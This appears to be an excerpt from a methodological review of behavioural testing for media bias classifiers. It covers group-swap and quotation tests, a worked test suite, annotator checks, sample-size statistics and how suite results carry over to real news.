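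Wessel trained one RoBERTa model on BABE and another on the enlarged dataset, then ran both on the 2024 templates for these six categories. The table shows the average F1 over each category's three groups and the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups.

| Category | Average F1, BABE | Average F1, BiasAdapt | Gap, BABE | Gap, BiasAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
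| Origin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Wessel's main measure of reliance on spurious cues is the variance of the three groups' F1 scores:

V = [(F₁ − F̄)² + (F₂ − F̄)² + (F₃ − F̄)²] / 3

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the scores for the three groups and F̄ is their average. The variance fell in four of the six categories. The paper reports no change for origin and religion, though the gaps in both widened slightly.

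Political affiliation is the most convincing success. The score rose for all three groups, and the score for right-wing terms, previously the lowest, rose from 0.80 to 0.91. Gender is the greatest success if measured by variance, which fell from 0.001 to 0.000003. But F1 dropped to 0.54 for male, female and non-binary terms, close to the 0.50 or so that random guessing would score on a test set where half the sentences are biased.

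The variance is zero whenever the three scores are equal, whether they are all 1.00 or all 0.54. Low variance is a good result only if the scores also stay high, and for gender they did not.

Wessel doesn't establish why they fell. The swaps may have given some training sentences the wrong label. Wessel's example, "She is caring and nurturing", fits a stereotype about women, but the same sentence with "he" may challenge a stereotype. If both versions keep the label "biased", the model learns that gender makes no difference, even though the original may be biased because it pairs those traits with a woman. Other swaps have this problem to a lesser degree. For example, "socialist" may accurately describe one politician but be a smear against another.

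Chance may also have contributed. Only four templates test gender, so losing one of them could account for much of the drop. The paper reports a single comparison of the two models, and retraining them with different random seeds might have given a different result.

Researchers can avoid some bad swaps by checking the sentences first. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which swaps politicians' names to test language models, leaves out sentences that mention a unique role or event, or a relationship too specific to apply to anyone else. These rules would probably exclude BABE's sentence about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez embracing the term "Democratic socialism", since it would be false of most other politicians.

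### Two classifiers with almost the same F1

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that such tests can reveal differences that do not show up in F1. They trained one RoBERTa classifier on about 3,000 BABE sentences with human labels and another on about 34,000 news sentences labelled by a majority vote of three small language models (Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B). On the same 1,000 BABE test sentences, the classifier trained on human labels had an F1 of 0.838, and the one trained on model labels had an F1 of 0.843.

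Horych and colleagues then ran five behavioural tests. The table converts their pass rates into failure rates.

| Test | Expected result | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual sentences (MFT) | Neutral | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Replace one place with another (INV) | Same label | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Replace names with pronouns (INV) | Same label | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Replace one minority with another (INV) | Same label | 10.5% | 14.8% |
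| Add loaded adjectives and adverbs to neutral sentences (DIR) | Biased | 58.7% | 33.6% |

The classifiers' F1 scores differ by only half a point, but the classifier trained on model labels had a 25-point lower failure rate on added loaded words. The one trained on human labels was more consistent in all three invariance tests. Someone who wants to catch obvious slant might choose a different classifier from someone who wants equal treatment of minorities, but the F1 scores are too close to help either of them decide.

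The high failure rate on loaded words is surprising because the 2024 word analysis suggested that a similar model relied on such words too much. Both findings could be true if the model reacts to some loaded words but not others. Unnatural test sentences may also explain some of the failures. In one example, the altered text refers to "up to outrageous 400 million doses" of a vaccine, which is ungrammatical. A model trained on real news might handle "an outrageous 400 million doses" better.

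The invariance results are easier to interpret than those from 2024 because they measure consistency directly. Replacing names with pronouns rarely changed the prediction, which suggests that the classifier trained on human labels did not depend much on names. Swapping minorities changed its prediction about one time in ten. The paper's example for this test closely follows one of Wessel and Horych's religion templates, so this test is the closest to a repeat of their group test. Horych and colleagues do not report the number of cases per test, so gaps of one or two points between the classifiers could be noise.

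These results also weaken Wessel and Horych's reason for testing only one model in the 2024 study, which was that the choice of model has little effect on overall performance in media bias detection. That may be true of F1, but the two RoBERTa classifiers here had similar F1 scores and still behaved quite differently because their training data differed. The 48% on quotations therefore applies to one trained model, and other classifiers could do much better or worse.

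### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the quotation test on a newer media bias classifier or a current language model. Horych and colleagues left it out of their tests, and BiasAdapt's evaluation used only the group templates. The quotation failure from 2024 may therefore persist in tools built on BABE-trained classifiers, such as *AutoJourn*. Large language models may avoid this failure because they handle context far better than older classifiers, but this is a guess.

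Two recent studies test related behaviour. In their 2026 experiment, Wessel and colleagues varied the definition of bias and left the articles unchanged. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes a kind of invariance test for four language models, including GPT-5.4, used as judges of bias. The test changes spelling and punctuation without adding, removing or reordering content words, so a judge's answer should stay the same. Neither study tests quotations or swapped identity terms in news.

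*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) provides the closest evidence on spurious cues in recent models. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, had to find passages in 50 news articles that could trigger a cognitive bias in readers. One of the nine triggers was authority bias, in which a source's standing takes the place of evidence. Two trained annotators had marked the same articles, and a third person decided the final labels.

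Given ten annotated articles as examples, the models named the triggers in an article nearly as well as the annotators did. Their F1 scores were 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.745 for one annotator scored against the other. The models were much worse at finding the passages responsible, where the best model's F1 was 0.22 and the annotators' was 0.50.

The models over-reported the three triggers with the most obvious surface signs: negative words, cited authorities and references to the past. On average, they found authority bias in 30 articles, compared with 19 in the final labels. Of the passages they marked for these three triggers, 61% were in text that the final labels did not mark for any trigger. Where the models marked authority bias in such text, 59% of the passages contained a term such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. All six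 models marked a sentence that only credited a fact to a public health agency.

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues rather than to what makes a passage manipulative. This resembles the 2024 finding about loaded words. However, the annotators had a codebook that explained when a cited authority does not count, while the models had only a one-line definition of each trigger and at most ten examples. Those short definitions could explain some of the mistakes. The researchers also left the articles unaltered, so their results don't show whether removing the health agency's name would have changed any model's answer.

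## Building a test suite for media bias and judging its results

The people who build a test suite have to decide what counts as bias before they write any test cases, because people rate the same article differently under different definitions. For example, a newsroom testing a classifier that its editors will use on drafts could define a report as biased if its own wording, choice of facts or choice of speakers favours one side of a dispute. Under this rule, loaded words in a quotation would not count against a report that names the speaker.

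Other people could reasonably reject the newsroom's rule about quotations, since a reporter can smear someone by quoting a hostile source. A test suite cannot settle that argument. A classifier that passes has applied the newsroom's rule to the newsroom's cases, and anyone with a different rule would have to relabel the cases and rerun the tests. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark developers to state which aspects of a concept they leave out. The main aspect left out here is an outlet's choice of stories, which is hard to test because each case would have to include several weeks of the outlet's output.

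### A worked suite

The table applies the newsroom's rule to the invented story about bus fares. Each cell gives one sample case and the expected result.

| Behaviour | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | "The council rammed through another punishing fare hike." Expected: biased | In the same sentence, "The council" becomes "Councillors". Expected: same label | "The council raised bus fares" becomes "The council slapped higher fares on passengers". Expected: neutral, then biased |
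| Attribution and quotation | "Opposition leader Ana Ruiz called the fare rise 'a disgrace'." Expected: neutral | "Ana Ruiz" becomes "Paul Weber". Expected: same label | The attribution disappears, leaving "The fare rise is a disgrace." Expected: neutral, then biased |
| Identity terms | "Muslim leaders met the mayor on Monday to discuss bus routes." Expected: neutral | "Muslim" becomes "Christian". Expected: same label | Empty |
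| Framing | Empty | A report gets new wording, with the same facts in the same order. Expected: same label | A report opens with the cost to commuters and the night routes saved. In the new version the cost fills the headline and opening, and the night routes come last. Expected: neutral, then biased |
| Omission | A report leaves out the free travel for children. The classifier also receives the council's minutes. Expected: biased | A report loses the number of the meeting room. Expected: same label | A report loses the free travel for children. The classifier also receives the minutes. Expected: neutral, then biased |
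| Source selection | A report of the 7–4 vote quotes all four opponents and none of the seven supporters. Expected: biased | One opponent replaces another who made the same point. Expected: same label | A report quotes two people from each side, then two more opponents replace the supporters. Expected: neutral, then biased |

The MFT cells need both biased and neutral cases, so that a classifier cannot pass by always giving the same answer. The biased cases also need to include both praise and criticism. If every loaded sentence criticized the council, a classifier that flagged all criticism of the council would pass. The suite should therefore include loaded praise, such as "The council's courageous fare reform passed on Tuesday."

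Two cells are empty. The identity row has no DIR test because replacing one group with another should not move the answer in either direction. Adding a group's name where it is irrelevant, as in "A Muslim driver was fined for speeding", could well make a report more biased, but that would test the choice of facts and need its own row. Framing has no MFT because many readers would disagree about how to label a single, neutrally worded account of what the rise costs commuters. Empty cells are normal in this method. Ribeiro and colleagues marked three of the nine cells in their illustration of CheckList as not applicable.

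The identity row could also cover the names of news outlets. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* points out that developers often label an article's political bias solely by the outlet that published it. A model trained on such labels can learn to recognise the outlet instead of the slant. Replacing one outlet's name with another's would reveal this.

### Why omission needs a second document

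The report alone gives a classifier no evidence that the free travel for children is missing. If the classifier scores sentences one by one, deleting a sentence leaves the scores of the others unchanged. It would always fail an omission test that required a higher bias score and always pass one that only required the score not to fall. The result would depend entirely on which expectation the tester chose, so it would not be evidence about omission.

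A classifier that reads whole articles might give the cut report a higher score just because it is shorter. The INV test checks for this by removing the meeting-room number. If that raises the score as much as removing the free travel does, the classifier is reacting to the cut itself. The two deletions should therefore be about the same length.

The second document can be the council's minutes or a fuller report of the same vote. BASIL's sets of three articles on the same event would be a good source of real pairs. The omission tests only work for systems that can compare documents, so developers should report the row as untested for all others.

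### Directional tests and confident classifiers

CheckList's DIR tests often compare a model's probabilities before and after an edit, which works badly if the model is very confident. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, tested a BERT sentiment model whose average confidence was 0.97. Some DIR tests were impossible to fail because its confidence could hardly rise. A bias test that requires another loaded word to raise the probability of bias by 0.1 would instead be impossible to pass if the sentence already has a probability of 0.97.

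Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that confidence is not the same as intensity. A classifier can be equally sure that a mildly loaded sentence and a vicious one are biased. The DIR tests in the table avoid both problems by starting from a neutral text and ending with a clearly biased one, so the tester only has to count changes of label. But these tests cannot show whether a classifier rates slight bias below severe bias.

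### Checking cases with annotators

The person who writes a case may be wrong about its label, so several other people should judge it without seeing the intended answer. Wang and colleagues instead had people review a language model's answers, partly because high agreement is hard to achieve on whole articles. This is practical for a tool that labels news every day, but in a test suite it could hide the disagreements that developers need to find.

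HateCheck's rule that at least four of five annotators must agree with the intended label is a good one for a media bias suite to follow. Röttger and colleagues dropped a whole template when one of its cases failed this check, so that the suite would still cover each group equally. Annotators could also flag cases as unrealistic, but they flagged only 23, and no case was flagged by more than one annotator. The same option would help a media bias suite, since some earlier tests used odd or ungrammatical sentences.

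More media bias cases would probably fail this check. If each annotator independently agrees with the intended label with probability p, the chance that at least four out of five agree is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

Suppose a test case is usable only if at least four of five annotators give it the intended label, and that they label independently. If each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing that label, about 92% of cases will be usable. The share falls to 74% when the chance is 80%, and to 53% when it is 70%. A team that expects the 80% figure and wants 60 usable cases would need to write about 82.

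For INV tests, annotators have to judge both versions, preferably with different people for each. The pair is usable only if both versions get the same label. Wessel's BiasAdapt kept the original label after every swap, but Wessel suggests human checks of this kind for future work, particularly for gender.

Dropping disputed cases makes a suite less ambiguous than real news, where much of the bias is debatable. Developers can keep those cases in a separate set, together with each annotator's vote, and compare the classifier's probabilities with the vote shares. The annotators should also differ politically, because five people with the same outlook could agree on a label that many readers would reject.

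### Minimal pairs from real news

Template sentences are easy to control but rarely read like news. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose editing real test examples instead. An expert makes small changes to an example that usually change its correct label. The edited versions form a contrast set.

For instance, an expert could change "The minister finally admitted that the scheme had failed" to "The minister said that the scheme had failed". The topic and the politician stay the same, so a classifier that relied only on those cues would give both sentences the same label and get one of them wrong.

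Gardner and colleagues measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. This is a strict standard. If a model is right 85% of the time on each of three sentences and its errors are independent, its consistency is only about 61% (0.85³).

Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original test sets for all ten datasets. On film reviews, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, with a consistency of 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on a sample of the edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. The largest drop was on a reading comprehension dataset, where another model's F1 fell from 0.799 to 0.542.

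Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours. Edits that required reanalyzing a sentence's grammar took about 15 minutes each. Rewriting a whole article to change its framing could easily take that long.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's own developers write its contrast sets, ideally before release and without looking at any model's answers. Cases written to defeat one classifier may reveal little beyond that classifier's particular weaknesses. BABE's developers know its labelling rules best, but they may also overlook what they missed when building it, so outsiders should validate the cases.

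Templates are still better for identity terms, because swaps in real news often make a sentence false or absurd.

### Cases written by language models

Language models can write hundreds of test cases in minutes. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed included items generated by language models. They advise developers to check the quality of all items, especially generated ones. Native speakers who checked machine-written hate speech cases found that many of the cases did not test the intended behaviour. Wessel found that some of GPT-3.5's word swaps left a sentence grammatical but unrealistic or meaningless.

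Recent evidence from software testing is mixed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four language models wrote test suites for programs from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the correct, human-written program. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted it most often, but they rejected only 13% of incorrect programs, a figure based on just seven projects. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of incorrect programs, but only 42% accepted the correct one. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title.

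Developers often discover that a software test is faulty when a correct program fails it. Bias tests can't be checked this way because no classifier gives answers that everyone accepts. The annotators who label the other cases should therefore label machine-written ones too, and check that each case tests the right behaviour. It is also safer not to use the suite to rank the model that wrote it, because the cases may reflect how that model identifies bias.

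### How many cases a suite needs

Cases from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases they are worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 cases from ten templates give about as much information as 20 independent cases, while 1,000 cases from 100 templates give about as much as 182. Writing a new template is therefore far more useful than adding words to an old one. HateCheck's template-based cases averaged about eight per template, while the 2024 group test for media bias averaged 68.

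To measure a failure rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 62 independent cases. A classifier that passes 60 out of 60 cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 5%. Confidence intervals should also account for cases that share a template. *BOBA* calculates its intervals with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly samples whole software projects at random and recalculates the result. A bias suite could sample whole templates in the same way.

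With 60 independent cases in each of the 16 filled cells, the worked suite would have 960 cases. INV and DIR cases need two texts each, which brings the total to 1,620 texts. The rows for loaded wording, quotation and identity terms use 780 sentences. If five annotators worked at the same pace and pay as BABE's, labelling all 780 would cost about €1,460.

The other three rows use 840 articles. Participants in Wessel and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 176 seconds on their first article and 104 on their sixth. At three minutes per article, five annotators would need 210 hours in total, which would cost about €3,150. Labeling the whole suite would cost less than half as much as labeling BABE did, not counting rejected cases or the time needed to write cases.

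Running 16 tests also makes false discoveries likely. If two classifiers are equally good at everything and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. The Bonferroni correction, which Wessel and colleagues used when comparing definitions, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold would be 0.05/16 = 0.003, which makes real differences much harder to detect with 60 cases. Developers who care mainly about quotations and identity terms should name those tests in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

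### Reporting the results

The table shows part of a report on an invented classifier, E. The percentages after the semicolons are 95% intervals.

| Test | Independent cases | Correct labels | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording, MFT | 60 | 54 of 60 (90%; 80–95%) | Not applicable |
| Quotation of loaded words, MFT | 60 | 30 of 60 (50%; 38–62%) | Not applicable |
| Attribution removed, DIR | 60 pairs | 87 of 120 (73%) | 27 of 60 (45%; 33–58%); all 60 should change |
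| Identity terms swapped, INV | 60 pairs | 102 of 120 (85%) | 6 of 60 (10%; 5–20%); none should change |
| Ordinary news sentences | 740 | Macro F1 0.83 | Not applicable |

Readers need the last two columns together because a classifier that never flagged anything would score perfectly on invariance, since changing the identity terms would not change its predictions. But if half the pairs were biased, it would get only 60 of the 120 labels right. BiasAdapt showed a milder version of this problem for gender, with equal scores for all three groups but a much lower average.

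Two failures can be equally common but differ greatly in importance. In CheckList's user trial, the highest severity rating meant that no model with the bug should be in production. Editors could rate a classifier's failures on a similar scale if the report included examples of them.

### Combining the tests into one score

Someone comparing ten classifiers may still want one ranking. Luz de Araujo and Roth average the pass rates of all the tests, s_T, and combine the result with the score on ordinary data, s_D, using the harmonic mean:

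G = 2 × s_T × s_D / (s_T + s_D)

G is low if either score is low, so a classifier cannot do well by passing the tests and failing on real text. But each test has very little effect on G. Suppose a classifier has a pass rate of 0.80 on all 16 tests and an F1 of 0.83 on ordinary news, so that G is 0.81. If its pass rate on quotations fell to zero, its average pass rate would fall to 0.75 and G would fall to 0.79, a drop of less than three points.

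Every overall score also weights its tests, even if nobody chose the weights. HateCheck's overall accuracy gives more weight to tests with more cases, and 68.8% of its cases are hateful, so a program that labeled every case hateful would score 68.8%, higher than either of the BERT models in the original study. If all tests are weighted equally instead, splitting one test into two doubles its influence.

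The people who will use the classifier should set the weights, since they know which errors do the most harm. A researcher comparing coverage of different groups would give more weight to the identity tests than an editor who mainly wants to remove loaded words.

Minimum standards may be more useful than weights. An editor could rule out any classifier that might fail on more than 20% of quotations, then choose among the rest by F1. With 60 test cases, a classifier could fail at most five if its 95% confidence interval had to stay below 20%. Either way, developers should publish the separate results so that other users can apply their own standards.

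### Training on the tests

Once a suite has revealed a weakness, developers may want to train the classifier on similar cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this with BERT in *Checking HateCheck*, training it on part of HateCheck and testing it on a kind of case they had left out.

Accuracy improved on behaviours and identity groups that were missing from the training cases, but not when a whole class of related behaviours was missing, such as every test involving negation. Macro F1 on ordinary tweets also fell significantly. In the worst example, the model's probability for the correct label of a hateful tweet dropped from 98% to 0.06%.

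Their 2023 study extended the experiment to CheckList's three original tasks. The table shows results for sentiment analysis, with G as a percentage.

| Training | Accuracy on film reviews | G, tests used in training | G, new tests | G, new abilities | G, new test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews only | 91.7% | No tests used | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Film reviews, then tests | 82.3% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
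| Film reviews, then both together | 90.8% | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |

The gains shrank as the new tests became less like the training cases, and disappeared for new test types. Mixing film reviews with the tests during training prevented most of the damage to performance on ordinary data. Results on the other two tasks were less encouraging. In reading comprehension, training on the tests alone reduced the share of exactly correct answers on ordinary data from 84.6% to 3.8%.

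One sentiment model trained only on INV and DIR tests learned the shortcut of giving the same answer almost every time. It labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods.

A suite can also lose its independence when a classifier's training data targets the same weaknesses, even if nobody copied the suite's cases. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a classifier trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions of it. The classifier correctly labelled 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones. But the paper warns that many of the training examples exploited the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so the suite may not have been a truly independent test.

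Developers of a media bias suite could keep some templates private, and perhaps a whole row. Anyone who added quotations to a classifier's training data could then test whether the classifier had improved on unfamiliar kinds of quotation. They would also need to check that its F1 on ordinary news had not fallen.

### From test results to real news

The best evidence on whether test results carry over to real text comes from hate speech detection. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The detection systems' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets.

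Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluations greatly overestimate performance in real use. That is true for a moderator who has to deal with the false alarms, but the rarity of hate speech in real use could explain much of the gap. About 69% of the English HateCheck cases are hateful, compared with an average of 0.7% of the tweets. A classifier that caught 80% of the hateful texts and falsely flagged 5% of the harmless ones on both sets would have a precision of 97% on HateCheck and 10% on the tweets.

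On average, 32% of the 50 tweets the systems rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Some neutral tweets with high scores only mentioned someone else's hate speech, a case HateCheck also tests. The systems performed better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually targeted (correlation of 0.76).

Rankings were more consistent between HateCheck and real tweets than scores were. In all six languages that HateCheck covered, the system with the highest HateCheck score was also the best on real tweets. This evidence is limited, because Perspective was the top system in five of the six. In English and Spanish, the best open-source model came last of four on HateCheck but second on the tweets.

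Software engineers have found a similar problem with test suites. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* cites research that found a common measure of a suite's thoroughness was much less correlated with its ability to catch real faults once the researchers controlled for the suite's size.

Nobody appears to have done a study like *HateDay* for media bias. Such a study would require a random sample of news, labelled under the same definition as the suite. If 10% of sentences were biased, researchers would have to label about 2,460 sentences to find the 246 biased ones needed to measure a recall of 80% to within 5 points.

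Such a sample would also show how often each failure occurs in news, which a suite cannot do. For example, Classifier E wrongly flags half of the quotations of loaded words. If these quotations made up 4% of news sentences, they would cause false alarms on 2% of all sentences. If they made up 0.5%, they would cause false alarms on 0.25%, although the failure rate in the suite would be the same.

A random sample can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test. An editor reading a classifier's mistakes might notice that it flags match reports for words like "crushed" and "humiliated". Developers could then add a row for sports language. They should write the test cases from different reports, because they already know the classifier fails on the reports that revealed the problem.
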